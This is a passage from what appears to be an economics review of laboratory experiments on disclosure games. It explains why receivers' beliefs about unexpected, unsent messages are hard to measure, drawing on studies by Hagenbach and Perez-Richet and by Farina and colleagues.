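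This behaviour fits Jiang's purifiable truthful equilibrium. It doesn't refute truth-leaning, which assumes a vanishing bonus for telling the truth, too small to outweigh a real chance of gain. But truth-leaning's prediction about what people say when indifferent may seldom apply, since real receivers are rarely predictable enough to make anyone indifferent.

### Why beliefs about unexpected messages are hard to observe

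These experiments have not directly tested the other premise of truth-leaning, that receivers take an unused message at face value. Naive receivers provide some indirect support, since people who partly take evidence at face value even when senders are clearly selecting it may well do the same with an unexpected message. But truth-leaning requires receivers to take only unused messages at face value and to discount the messages that imitators use, and naive receivers don't discount either kind of message.

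It is hard to reward receivers for accurately stating what they would believe after a message that nobody sends. Experimenters usually pay for stated beliefs by comparing them with what turned out to be true, but an unsent message has no true frequency to use. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet asked about every message but had to exclude the unsent ones from the payment. Farina and Leccese asked only about messages that senders had sent.

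One of Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's sessions gives some evidence on such beliefs, because no sender in it ever showed just one yellow card. When asked what that message would have meant, the seven receivers put an average of 71% on the mixed hand, where the sender would have had something to hide, and 29% on two yellow cards, where the sender would not. This fits the idea that people ask who would gain from a message, but the average is very imprecise and the receivers weren't paid for their answers. The session also can't test the face-value rule, because one card is never the whole truth about a hand of two.

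Waiting for senders to choose rare messages doesn't work well either. In the four treatments of Farina and colleagues' experiment where *N* was larger than *K*, only 17 of 2,070 observations had a sender who showed no balls. That is too few to measure how receivers react, and Farina and colleagues report no averages for them.

An experimenter could produce more of these unexpected messages by having a computer send them occasionally, but the computer's rule for choosing them would determine what receivers ought to believe. A rule that sometimes revealed everything a sender had would create the minimum probability of full disclosure that truth-leaning assumes, while one that revealed each document at random would create the leaks that support the original odds. To test the premise, the experimenter needs a participant to send the unexpected message and the receiver to decide for herself why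 he sent it.
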